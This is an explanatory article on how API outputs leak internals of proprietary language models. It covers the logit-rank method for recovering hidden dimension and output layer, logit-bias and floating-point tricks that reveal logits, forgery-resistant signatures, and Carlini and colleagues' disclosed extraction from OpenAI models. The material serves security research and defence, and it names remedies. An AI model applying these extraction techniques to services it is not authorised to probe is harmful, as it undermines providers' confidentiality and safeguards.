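# What API outputs reveal about the internals of proprietary AI models

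## What a model API returns and what its provider keeps secret

A model API (application programming interface) lets a customer send text to an AI model on its provider's computers and receive an answer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their strongest language models this way. The customer pays by the amount of text and never receives the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. Providers also keep secret how large the model is, how its parts fit together, and often which instructions and filters are used with it.

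Outsiders can still send questions and study the answers. Since 2016, computer security researchers have measured how much of a hidden model those answers reveal. Their findings range from theorems about one layer of the network to recovered texts that nobody outside the company can check. Following one request from start to finish is the easiest way to see where information gets out.

### One request, step by step

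Suppose a user types "She poured the tea into the" and asks for a continuation. The operator (the provider itself, or a business that builds a product on the provider's model) usually places a system prompt before this text, with instructions about task, tone and limits. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for requests to its models, describes this as a message "inserted into the model's context", and such instructions take precedence over the user's. Developers who call the API directly write this message themselves, but people using a finished chatbot don't normally see it.

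Software then splits the combined text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives vocabulary sizes of 32,000 tokens for Meta's LLaMA and about 100,000 for OpenAI's GPT-4.

The network converts the tokens into a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. The length of that list is the hidden dimension, between 4,096 and 8,192 in the LLaMA models. The last weight matrix, the output layer, turns the list into one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. In the notation of Carlini and colleagues, the whole model is

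f(p) = softmax(W · g(p))

where p is the prompt, g(p) the hidden state, and W the output layer, with one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in the hidden state. W is therefore much taller than it is wide, and several of the firmest results in the field rest on that shape.

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. With an invented vocabulary of only four tokens, the tea sentence might give this:

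| Token | Logit | e to the power of the logit | Probability | Logprob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 3 | 20.09 | 64% | −0.44 |
| pot | 2 | 7.39 | 24% | −1.44 |
| sink | 1 | 2.72 | 9% | −2.44 |
| sea | 0 | 1.00 | 3% | −3.44 |

The last column holds the logprob, the natural logarithm of the probability. Neighbouring logprobs differ by exactly 1, just as the logits do, so anyone who sees the logprobs learns the gaps between logits. They can't learn the logits' absolute level, because adding 10 to all four logits would leave every probability unchanged.

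Some APIs let customers change the scores through a setting called logit bias. A bias of 3 on "sea" would raise its logit to match that of "cup" and increase its probability from 3% to 40%. In 2023, OpenAI accepted biases between −100 and 100 on up to 300 tokens, according to Carlini and colleagues.

A decoding algorithm then picks one token. The simplest algorithm, greedy search, always picks the most probable token. Most open-ended text generation instead picks tokens at random, with decoding parameters that affect each token's chance of being picked. *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* (Naseh, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) defines the common parameters.

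Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "cup" rises from 64% to 86%. At 2, it falls to 46%, and the unlikely tokens become more probable. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add to 1. With k = 2, "cup" gets 73% and "pot" gets 27%. "Sink" and "sea" can then never appear, however often the user repeats the request.

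Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, "cup" and "pot" total only 88%, so top-p also keeps "sink". The size of the group changes from word to word. If "cup" alone had a probability of 95%, top-p would keep one token, while top-k would still keep two.

The system adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one, until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Naseh and colleagues describe the system as two black boxes in series, the language model followed by the decoding algorithm, and only the second box's output is visible.

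A safety filter is a component outside the main model that checks the input, the output or both. Google's API can block a prompt before the model generates an answer, while Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that intervene while the answer is streaming to the customer. The main model can also write a refusal itself because it was trained to decline, and this may look much the same to the user as a filter's block.

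### What comes back

Model APIs return metadata along with the text. Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse*, the list of fields in a reply from its Gemini models, includes the model version, token counts for the prompt and answer, and the reason generation stopped. It also has fields for the logprobs of the chosen tokens and the leading alternatives, each listed with the ID the model uses for that token. OpenAI offers up to 20 logprobs per position. The sample reply in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* has text, a stop reason and token counts, but no logprobs.

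Refusals often come with a label. Anthropic names the policy category that triggered the refusal, and its documentation shows a blocked reply with the category "cyber" and a sentence of explanation. OpenAI has an error code for its biology policy and a separate marker for answers that a content filter cut short. Google Cloud's reply has fields for numeric scores of the probability and severity of harm in each category, and its listed reasons for blocking a prompt include jailbreaking, an attempt to talk the model out of its restrictions. These labels exist to help developers handle errors, but an outsider can also use them to see which filter fired and, in Google's case, how strongly.

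Token counts can include text that the customer cannot see. Current models often write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that the company does not show customers this raw reasoning but counts it, bills for it as output, and provides a summary on request. In the guide's example, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are hidden reasoning.

The customer can also time the reply, even if the documentation doesn't list response time. Response time and billed token counts are side channels, which carry information through something other than the content of the answer. Many studies exclude them. Carlini and colleagues, for instance, assumed an API that leaked nothing through timing, so their results cover only the answers.

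On some models, customers can see and adjust less than they used to. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, a request that sets temperature, top-p or top-k can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, and the reply omits the text of the model's reasoning unless the developer asks for a summary. One of Anthropic's refusal categories is named "reasoning_extraction". In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers posted an error message stating that reasoning models do not support logprobs, although one developer still obtained some logprobs from GPT-5.1. A result from 2023 or 2024 may therefore depend on an output or a setting that the provider no longer offers.

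### What stays hidden, and the reasons providers give

The API does not return the model's weights, number of parameters, hidden dimension, architecture, training data or the amount of computing power used to train it. It also usually does not reveal the operator's system prompt and decoding settings, or how the safety filter works.

Disclosure has not improved with time. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual rating of AI developers, gives an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The two averages are not quite comparable, because the 2025 edition added new indicators and rated several companies for the first time. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, which includes its size and architecture, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

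In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI withheld the model's architecture, size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It did disclose that GPT-4 was a Transformer (the standard design for language models), that the training data were partly public and partly licensed, and that human feedback had shaped the final model. It also said it planned to give further details to additional third parties who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against scientific openness.

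That sentence gives the two reasons without explaining them. Carlini and colleagues, who quote it, say that competition matters because the models are expensive to train, and safety matters because a model is easier to attack when the attacker knows more about it.

The commercial reason for secrecy also applies to small settings, such as decoding parameters. Naseh and colleagues describe a company that wants the best decoding parameters for its product. It tries nine configurations, generates 100 paragraphs with each, and pays 20 people $3.50 each per paragraph to judge them, for a total of $63,000. A competitor who could infer the winning settings from the product's output would save that sum. The safety reason is harder to quantify, and whether secrecy protects anyone depends on the safeguard.

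### Copying a model and learning about it

Research on what APIs reveal about models goes back to *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Cloud companies had begun to let customers train small predictive models and charge others for each prediction. The paper starts from the tension between keeping such a model confidential and letting anyone query it. It defines model extraction as the attempt to duplicate a model's function through queries alone, ideally so that the copy's outputs fully match the original's.

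Simple models turned out to be easy to copy. A logistic regression, which weighs a list of input features and returns a probability, has one unknown weight per feature plus one unknown constant. Each precise probability the service returns gives one equation, so solving for all the unknowns takes about as many queries as there are unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues copied one such model on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a decision tree on BigML, a smaller provider, with 1,150 queries. They had trained the target models in their own accounts, so they could compare the copies with the originals.

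They also tested the obvious remedy of returning only the predicted class, without its probability. For several kinds of model, their attacks still produced copies that matched the target on more than 99% of possible inputs, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

In these small models, copying the behaviour was nearly the same as recovering the internals, because solving for the weights reproduced the model. A large language model's behaviour can be copied without recovering its internals. In a practice known as distillation, a company can train its own model on the answers of another company's model and obtain a surrogate that imitates the original well on many tasks. The surrogate may differ from the original in size and architecture, so building it doesn't reveal either feature of the original.

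Someone who learns the exact hidden dimension of a commercial model knows a definite fact about how it was built, but cannot generate text with that fact alone.

Carlini and colleagues make a related distinction between stealing a model for accuracy, where the copy performs as well as the target on some set of tasks, and for fidelity, where it gives the same output as the target on every input. Earlier high-fidelity methods worked only on small, simple networks, not on production language models, which take tokens as input, contain many kinds of component, are orders of magnitude larger and return numbers of limited precision. Research on large models has therefore tried to recover individual details, such as a dimension, one layer, a decoding setting, a hidden instruction or a filter's blocking rule.

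### How far anyone can check a finding

How reliable a recovered fact is depends on how it was checked. The best check compares the recovered value with the actual value (the ground truth), which only the provider has for a secret model. The evidence falls into six grades, from strongest to weakest.

1. A mathematical proof holds for every model that meets its assumptions, whoever runs it, but cannot establish that a particular service meets them.
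2. Confirmation by the provider settles the value for the model in question, as when OpenAI in 2024 confirmed the sizes that Carlini and colleagues had extracted from five of its models; outsiders have to take the company's word, and the result need not carry over to later models or changed APIs.
3. A test on an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, or on a system that the researchers configured themselves, measures the error of a method exactly, but cannot show that the method survives contact with a commercial service. Naseh and colleagues belong here, since they ran decoding algorithms of their own on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo and did not target a live product.
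4. A calibrated estimate takes a pattern from models of known size, such as the link between size and test scores, and reads off a value for the hidden one; it can give a plausible range, but cannot guarantee that the hidden model follows the pattern.
5. An audit of a live service can show that two endpoints answer differently, or that one has changed since last month, but seldom why.
6. A recovery without ground truth, such as a text that a chatbot produces when someone asks for its system prompt, shows that the model produced that text and perhaps that it does so consistently, but cannot show that the text matches the original.

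One paper can contain several grades of evidence. Carlini and colleagues prove a lemma about the output layer, test the resulting method on six open-weight models, and report that OpenAI confirmed their results for commercial models.

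## What can be proved about the output layer

The smallest LLaMA model computes all 32,000 of its logits from a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, so the logits can't all vary independently. Researchers have used this restriction to prove which facts about the output layer an outsider can and cannot recover.

### Why logits reveal the hidden dimension

Take an invented model with four tokens and a hidden dimension h of 2. Its output layer W has the rows (1, 0) for "cup", (0, 1) for "pot", (1, 1) for "sink" and (2, −1) for "sea". To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the two numbers in the token's row by the two numbers in the hidden state and adds the results. For the hidden state (1, 2), the logit of "sea" is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0. Three prompts might give this:

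| Prompt | Hidden state | cup | pot | sink | sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The logits for C equal twice those for B minus those for A, because the hidden states are related in the same way. The logits for any further prompt will also be a combination of those for A and B, since every pair of numbers is a combination of (1, 2) and (3, 1). Someone who sees only the logits will never find a third independent response, and can conclude that the model's hidden state has two numbers.

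The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. In Lemma 4.1, Carlini and colleagues place the complete logit vectors for n prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix Q. The rank of Q never exceeds h, because Q = W·H, where the columns of H are the n hidden states, and a product can't have a higher rank than either of its factors. The rank of Q equals h if W and H both have rank h.

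With exact logits, the count can't exceed h as long as the model's last step is linear. It falls short of h if the outsider sends too few prompts, if some columns of W are redundant, or if the hidden states never use some of their dimensions. Carlini and colleagues consider the last two very unlikely in large models, but their count for GPT-2 Small came to 757, although its hidden dimension is 768. More precise arithmetic showed that the model uses all 768 dimensions, about a dozen of them very weakly.

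Rounding errors complicate the count, because they make every new response look slightly independent of the earlier ones. Researchers therefore compute the singular values of Q, which measure how far the responses spread in each independent direction, and look for a sharp drop. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) reports a drop of fourteen orders of magnitude after the 64th singular value for a toy model with 64 hidden dimensions.

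A provider could also distort the count on purpose. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide by adding columns to W and feeding them random noise. The lemma still holds for the altered layer, but the count no longer matches the width of the network behind it. A nonlinear step inside the output layer could break the lemma's main assumption.

Yang and colleagues formalised this restriction in 2017 as the softmax bottleneck, which limits the predictions a model can express. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, used it to study hidden models at the same time as Carlini and colleagues. They also point out that once somebody has h independent full responses, h suitable logits from any new response determine the rest. In the toy model, "sink" is always "cup" plus "pot", and "sea" is always twice "cup" minus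 "pot".

### Why W stays partly unknown

Carlini and colleagues prove that an outsider can use the same matrix of responses to recover the output layer W in unknown coordinates, as W·G, where G is an h × h matrix the outsider doesn't know.

The toy example shows why G stays hidden. If we replace the rows of W with (1, 1), (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and every hidden state (x, y) with (x − y, y), prompt A's hidden state becomes (−1, 2), but its logits are still 1, 2, 3 and 0. The two changes cancel for every other prompt too, so no one can tell from the logits which version the provider is running.

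In a real model, the rest of the network must be able to produce the altered hidden states. A transformer can, because each layer reads the hidden state and adds the result of a calculation back to it. Applying one matrix to everything the layers write, and its inverse wherever a layer reads, gives the same calculation in different coordinates. Two sets of weights with different output layers then give identical answers to every prompt, so queries cannot distinguish them.

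This argument treats the weights as arbitrary real numbers. Large production models often store each weight in 4 or 8 bits, and in principle only one of the infinitely many candidates W·G would have entries that can all be stored at that precision. Carlini and colleagues mention this as a possible way to recover W itself. The search is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method for all cases, though particular cases may be easier.

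The hidden state has the same ambiguity. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues prove in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) that a full set of output probabilities determines the final hidden state up to multiplication by an unknown matrix. The full set of probabilities at one generation step therefore contains all the information about the prompt that the output layer received.

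### How normalisation narrows the choice

Nearly all current language models normalise the hidden state just before the output layer. RMSNorm, the simpler of the two common methods, divides the hidden state by the root mean square of its entries. This gives every hidden state the same length, so they all lie on a sphere. A learned rescaling usually follows, which can be treated as part of W. The output layer stretches and turns the sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid.

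This rules out most candidates for G. Suppose the toy model had produced the hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. In the alternative version they become (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (−0.2, 0.8), with lengths 1, 1.41 and 0.82. An outsider who knows that the model normalises its hidden states can reject that version.

Rotations and reflections preserve every length, so the test cannot rule them out. Carlini and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is unavoidable, because rotating a vector and then normalising it gives the same result as normalising it first. For a hidden dimension of 4,096, the ellipsoid reduces the unknown numbers in G from about 16.8 million to 8.4 million. Fitting the ellipsoid takes so much computation that researchers have done it only for small models. In Khilar's 64-dimensional toy model, after the best rotation, the recovered layer matched the true one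 to within rounding error.

A model's logits can also reveal which type of normalisation it uses. The other common method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the average of the hidden state's entries, which removes one dimension. Carlini and colleagues identified the method used by GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models from the logits alone.

### The layer beneath

Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to continue into the next layer down, because the inner layers are nonlinear. The earlier methods for small networks handled nonlinear layers, but they rely on changing the input by tiny amounts, which is impossible when the input is made of whole tokens.

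Khilar asks whether the outputs contain enough information. In another toy network, the inputs vary in only 8 directions, pass through a nonlinear layer of 32 units, and produce hidden states of 64 numbers. Counting independent responses gives 40. This is higher than 8 because the hidden states lie on a curved surface, which can need extra dimensions to fit in, just as a circle needs two dimensions even though one number, the angle, fixes a point on it. Khilar also looked at small neighbourhoods of the hidden states, where the surface is almost flat, and measured a dimension of 7 to 8. An outsider can therefore learn that the layer beneath has a bottleneck and roughly how narrow it is.

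Most of that layer's weights cannot be determined from the model's outputs. Its first weight matrix has 2,048 entries, 64 for each of the 32 units, but its inputs occupy only 8 of the 64 possible directions. What the matrix does to the other 56 directions never affects an output, so 1,792 of its degrees of freedom, or 87.5%, cannot be recovered. The number of units is also uncertain, because adding two units that cancel each other would leave every output unchanged.

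The 87.5% follows from the choice of 8 directions. If the inputs spanned all 64 directions, this kind of freedom would disappear, although the cancelling units would still be possible. Khilar leaves a theorem for realistic architectures to future work. Nobody has proved that the inner layers of commercial models are unrecoverable or published a method for recovering them.

### The constant that probabilities hide

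The proofs above assume access to logits, but commercial APIs return at most logprobs, which stay the same when a constant is added to every logit. Adding the constant multiplies each exponential in the softmax and their sum by the same factor, which cancels when the exponential is divided by the sum.

The rank argument still holds despite this loss. An outsider can subtract the average logprob in each response from every logprob in it, which gives the same numbers as subtracting the average logit from every logit. For prompt A in the toy model, the average logit is 1.5 and the result is (−0.5, 0.5, 1.5, −1.5). After the same subtraction for B and C, the numbers for C are still twice those for B minus those for A. The subtraction can lower the rank by at most one.

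The averages are lost. They are 1.5, 3.25 and 5 in the three toy responses, so the missing constant changes from prompt to prompt. This leaves part of the output layer unknown, because adding the same pair of numbers to every row of W changes only the averages.

*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) showed that rounding can reveal the constant. The method works even on an API that returns only the chosen token, as long as the API accepts logit biases. It relies on the fact that floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits, so the gaps between large numbers are wider than the gaps between small ones.

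A machine that keeps three decimal digits can store 9.83 but must round 10.23 to 10.2. Suppose "cup" has a logit of 9.90 and "pot" has 9.70, and the customer adds biases of 0.30 and 0.53. The exact sums are 10.20 and 10.23, which both round to 10.2, so the words tie. With both logits 0.40 lower, the probabilities without bias are the same, but the sums are 9.80 and 9.83, and "pot" wins. If the software settles ties in favour of "cup", the customer sees a different word in each case and learns something about the absolute size of the logits. Real systems use binary digits, 24 of them in the format that Chen and Gong study, and the gap between neighbouring storable numbers doubles at every power of two.

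Their theorem has several conditions:

- The logits stay exactly the same each time the customer repeats the prompt.
- The software rounds each bias separately and then performs one correctly rounded addition per token.
- The software always picks the highest score and settles ties by a fixed rule, which the customer needn't know.
- The customer knows an interval that contains the logits and that the permitted biases can reach.

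Under these conditions, 52 queries are enough to recover two original logits exactly, along with the rule for ties between them. Two queries select the tokens, and at most 50 more, or 49 for negative logits, recover the values and the tie rule. Chen and Gong also prove that no deterministic method can guarantee this result with fewer than 46 queries after the tokens have been selected, so there is little room for improvement. Someone who already knows the differences between all the logits can calculate every logit from one recovered value.

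The method was tested on 11 public models from seven families, with 14 million to 4 billion parameters. Each model received 64 prompts, for a total of 704 cases. One interval per model was chosen in advance using the true logits, which an outsider wouldn't have, from separate prompts. In 504 cases the logits met the theorem's range condition, and the method recovered them exactly every time. In the other 200, it gave a wrong answer 103 times and no answer 97 times.

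A broader search tries many intervals and switches to other tokens when a pair fails. On stored logits, it solved 632 of the 704 cases and gave no wrong answers. It needs far more than 52 queries, though, averaging 2,428 calls per prompt on GPT-Neo, a small open model. A narrower search recovered the logits of Qwen3-0.6B in all 384 runs on three common serving programs, with an average of 118.5 calls.

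The researchers controlled the systems in all of these tests. A shared commercial service may not meet the first condition, because a model's logits can change slightly with the number of prompts it processes at once (the batch size). Chen and Gong ran 16 prompts at two batch sizes and recovered the logits correctly every time, but for 15 of the prompts the logits differed slightly between the two batch sizes.

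Knowing the constant completes the output layer, though it doesn't help anyone imitate a model because it has no effect on ordinary answers. Using only chosen tokens, Chen and Gong recovered all 512 rows of a tiny story-writing model's output layer, including the part that probabilities don't reveal, up to an unknown matrix G. They needed about 14,300 token choices per prompt, almost all of them to find the differences between logits.

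The remedy is to subtract the largest logit from every logit before adding the bias. In the decimal example, both cases then start from 0 and −0.20, so no bias can distinguish them. Chen and Gong prove that this removes the leak whenever the stored logits differ by an exact constant. In 38,968 comparisons between shifted copies of the same logits, the original software gave different tokens 2,578 times. Subtracting before adding the bias reduced that to zero, while subtracting afterward made no difference. The change seems to affect customers little. None of 9,216 random biases led to a different token, although 369 of 3,168 biases chosen to fall close to a tie did.

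### Signatures that are hard to forge

The geometry of the output layer can also serve as a signature. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) uses the fact that each model's logprobs lie on its own ellipsoid, which the paper calls an ellipse. Anyone who knows the ellipse can test whether a model produced a full set of logprobs by checking whether they lie on it. To forge the signature, someone without the weights would have to produce new logprobs that pass this check.

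The only known way to forge an output is to work out the ellipse first. Its equation has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, where d is the hidden dimension. That is 5 for a flat ellipse and about 8.4 million when d is 4,096. The forger needs roughly one full response per coefficient. If the API reveals only a few logprobs at a time, each response takes a number of queries proportional to d. The total grows slightly faster than d³ because the forger runs out of one-token prompts and has to use longer ones.

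Fitting the ellipse takes time proportional to d⁶, where d is the hidden dimension, so doubling d multiplies the computation by 64. Finlayson and colleagues fitted ellipses of up to 256 dimensions and extrapolated that the fit would take thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters, though they offer this figure only as a rough guide.

These numbers give a weaker guarantee against forgery than they appear to. In the worst case, a forger needs a number of responses proportional to d². But d⁶ is only the running time of known methods, and a better algorithm could lower it. A running time that grows as a fixed power of d also falls well short of what cryptographers require. The researchers also cannot rule out a way to produce points on the ellipse without fitting it.

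A signature based on token rankings has a stronger guarantee. A ranking lists the tokens from most to least probable, without the probabilities. In the toy model, the logit of "cup" is always exactly halfway between those of "pot" and "sea", so "cup" always ranks between them. Only 8 of the 24 orders can occur. In real models, only a tiny fraction of orders can occur, and a ranking from one model is almost certainly impossible for another.

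Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that finding an output layer that can produce a given set of rankings is ∃R-hard. ∃R, short for the existential theory of the reals, is the class of problems that amount to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. An ∃R-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

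The proof uses output layers with only two columns, so each row is a point in a plane. Tokens rank according to how far their points lie in a given direction. As that direction turns through half a circle, each pair of tokens swaps places once, which gives a sequence of rankings. Some sequences follow this swapping rule even though no arrangement of points can produce them, and the smallest example has five tokens. Mathematicians already knew that deciding whether points can produce a given sequence is ∃R-hard, and a fast forging method would also solve that problem.

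This kind of hardness concerns the worst case, and nobody knows how hard the average case is. In a small experiment, Finlayson and colleagues tried to fit a 128 × 64 output layer to rankings from another one. They succeeded in three of five attempts with 48 rankings and generally failed with more than 50. The three fitted layers could not produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the original. The theorem also covers only forged weights, and nobody has settled whether someone could forge individual rankings. It assumes that the forger sees only rankings. If an API also reveals logprobs, the rank method recovers W·G, and an exact copy of W·G would allow exactly the same rankings as W.

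Even without probabilities, the correlations between complete rankings reveal the hidden dimension and an approximation of W·G, provided that the hidden states follow a bell-shaped distribution and all logits vary by similar amounts. The approximation worked fairly well on a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, but it was far too coarse to forge the signature. A single training step that changed no weight by more than about 0.0001 made every tested full ranking impossible for the model to produce.

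An API could avoid the leak by returning only the top-ranked tokens. For the Pythia model, a list of about 370 to 16,000 tokens was long enough to identify the model but too short to expose its weights. OpenAI offers 20 tokens per position, which is far below that range.

### Copied behaviour, noise and text-only answers

None of these results produces a working copy of a model. Theorists have separately studied when queries are enough to learn a model's behaviour, whatever its weights. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (Liu and Moitra, 2024) gives an efficient method for models whose whole output distribution has low rank, which is a much stronger condition than having a narrow output layer.

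Real models seem to meet a looser version of that condition. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built large tables of logits, with a row for each opening text and a column for each pairing of a continuation with a possible next token. In a wide range of open models, a table of much lower rank closely approximated the original, and the shape of the output layer doesn't explain this. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), they prove that a polynomial number of logit queries is enough to learn a close approximation of any model whose tables are near enough to low rank.

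The open model they measured does not meet the theorem's condition. The theorem requires the error to shrink as a high power of the rank, but the measured error shrank only as the rank to the power 0.1. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank about 1,000 times higher.

If a provider adds random noise to every logit, the responses become linearly independent and their exact rank no longer reveals h, but the drop in the singular values can remain visible. In Khilar's toy model, the hidden dimension was still counted correctly when the noise was as large as the logits, while the error in the recovered weights grew in proportion to the noise. The hidden dimension is therefore much harder to conceal than the weights. Carlini and colleagues found the same dimension for a LLaMA model at 16, 8 and 4 bits, so storing the weights less precisely doesn't conceal it either.

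When an API returns only text, what customers can learn about the output layer depends largely on whether they can still set logit biases. If they can, one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most 16.6 bits, but many answers can be combined to estimate the logits. From this kind of limit, Carlini and colleagues calculate that any method that can bias 300 tokens at a time needs about three queries per logit to reach 18 bits of precision when the logits are evenly spread. Their best method needed 3.7.

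Without biases or logprobs, a customer could only repeat a prompt and count how often each token appears. A token with a probability of one in a million would turn up about once in a million tries, and the rank method needs values for more than h tokens. No theorem described here rules out getting those values by counting, but none provides a practical way to do it.

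## Extractions that OpenAI confirmed

By March 2024, OpenAI had confirmed that outside researchers, Carlini and colleagues, had extracted the correct hidden dimension from five of its commercial models. They used the rank method, which counts how many of a model's responses are independent of each other. The method needs the scores of thousands of tokens for each prompt, but OpenAI's API returned only five.

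### How five logprobs became a full response

In 2023, the API returned the logprobs of the five most probable tokens at each position and also accepted logit biases. A customer who used both features in one request could push any token in a 100,000-token vocabulary into the top five and read its logprob.

Suppose an API returns only the top two logprobs for the tea sentence. Without a bias, it returns "cup" at −0.44 and "pot" at −1.44. A bias of 5 on "sea" raises its logit from 0 to 5, and the API then returns "sea" at −0.19 and "cup" at −2.19. "Sea" now leads "cup" by 2, so subtracting the bias of 5 shows that its original logit is 3 below that of "cup".

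In general, if R is a reference token that appears in every reply and i is a token that receives the bias B, then

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B

where z stands for the original logits and y for the logprobs in the biased reply. Carlini and colleagues print this equation with a minus sign before B, which appears to be a mistake. It would give −7 in the example, and the corresponding formula in the 2024 paper by Finlayson and colleagues has the sign used here.

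If the API returns five logprobs per reply, one is for the reference token and four are new. Getting the logits for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens therefore takes 25,000 requests per prompt, and the researcher has to repeat this for more prompts than the model has hidden dimensions. Finding only the number of hidden dimensions, h, takes fewer requests, because logits for slightly more than h tokens per prompt are enough.

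OpenAI had already removed an option that made extraction faster. Until 2023, its API could also return logprobs for the tokens in the customer's own prompt, so one request gave values at many positions.

### Permission, confirmation and deletion

Carlini and colleagues write in a blog post that they had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs behind products such as ChatGPT. They built a proof of concept in November and notified the affected companies in December. After the customary 90 days, Google changed its API, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The paper came out after both changes.

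The researchers asked OpenAI for permission before extracting anything. Nine of the 14 authors worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor, and one worked at OpenAI. They tested five OpenAI models because these were the only production models they could get advance permission to test. The paper lists GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 among the models whose APIs were vulnerable but reports no extraction from either.

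| Model | Hidden dimension | Queries and cost to find it | Error in recovered output layer | Queries and cost for the whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | under 2 million, $1 | 0.0005 | under 20 million, $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | under 4 million, $2 | 0.0007 | under 40 million, $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | under 4 million, $2 | not attempted | under 4 million, $12 (estimates) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | under 40 million, $200 | not attempted | under 400 million, $2,000 (estimates) |
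| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | under 40 million, $800 | not attempted | under 400 million, $8,000 (estimates) |

OpenAI confirmed all five dimensions, including the two that it asked the researchers not to publish. They published the other three because OpenAI had never confirmed those sizes before and had since deprecated the models, so disclosure did no harm.

Carlini and colleagues write that both attacks worked on all five models, but according to the notes to their results, they extracted the whole output layer only from ada and babbage. They did not attempt this on the other three, to keep those weights secure, and instead estimated the number of queries and the cost from the models' sizes. The query estimate for babbage-002 may be a misprint, since it equals the figure for extracting the dimension alone, while the cost is six times as high.

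The error column gives the root-mean-square difference between the recovered weights and the true ones. In the researchers' tests on open models, a randomly initialised output layer differed from the real one by about 0.02, roughly 30 to 40 times the errors in the table. The researchers measured the error after aligning the two layers with the best-fitting h × h matrix. Finding that matrix requires the true weights, so an outsider could have recovered the layer only up to an unknown h × h linear transformation.

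The researchers then deleted the extracted data. They later developed the test that distinguishes LayerNorm from RMSNorm and applied it to the logprobs they had from ada and babbage. Both models showed the LayerNorm pattern, as expected from models based on GPT-2's design. The researchers couldn't test the GPT-3.5 models because they had already deleted those logprobs.

Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the recovered layer. The model's width, or hidden dimension, is more informative because it tends to rise with the total number of parameters. In the blog post, they say they had previously dismissed model extraction as impractical.

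### What the count measures

The team first tested the method on six open-weight models. In five of them, the count matched the true dimension or fell one short. For example, it matched LLaMA 7B's 4,096 dimensions and came to 2,047 for a Pythia model with 2,048.

The exception was GPT-2 Small, where the count was 757 instead of 768 because rounding hid 11 weakly used dimensions. The researchers confirmed this by collecting 10,000 of the model's final hidden states, which varied in only 757 directions at the model's usual numerical precision.

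The method therefore measures how many directions the hidden states visibly use, which can be lower than the number the engineers chose. The two numbers differ by 1.4% in GPT-2 Small. They matched in OpenAI's five models, though only OpenAI could confirm this.

Errors in the collected responses can also make a count too high. Each response with an error looks independent of the rest, so it can add a dimension that the model doesn't have.

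### An unconfirmed estimate for GPT-3.5

This second problem affects the only published figure for GPT-3.5. Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same weakness independently and measured gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 between 1 and 19 February 2024, shortly before OpenAI changed its API. They collected nearly 6,000 full responses and looked for the drop in the singular values. On Pythia models with 512 to 1,024 dimensions, the drop had come exactly at the model's true dimension. On GPT-3.5 it came between 4,600 and 4,650.

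They nevertheless estimated the dimension at about 4,096. They reasoned that developers usually choose powers of two, that 4,096 is the nearest one below the measurement, and that errors in the data could only have raised the count. About 504 corrupted responses would be enough to raise it from 4,096 to 4,600.

Errors of this kind were plausible, because the API did not always return the same logprobs for the same request. Finlayson and colleagues suspected that several copies of the model ran on different hardware and gave slightly different results. They sorted the replies by the difference between the logprobs of two unbiased tokens, which varied from copy to copy. They estimated that, with four copies and a dimension of 4,096, the need for sorting would raise the cost of a full set of responses from $512 to $2,724.

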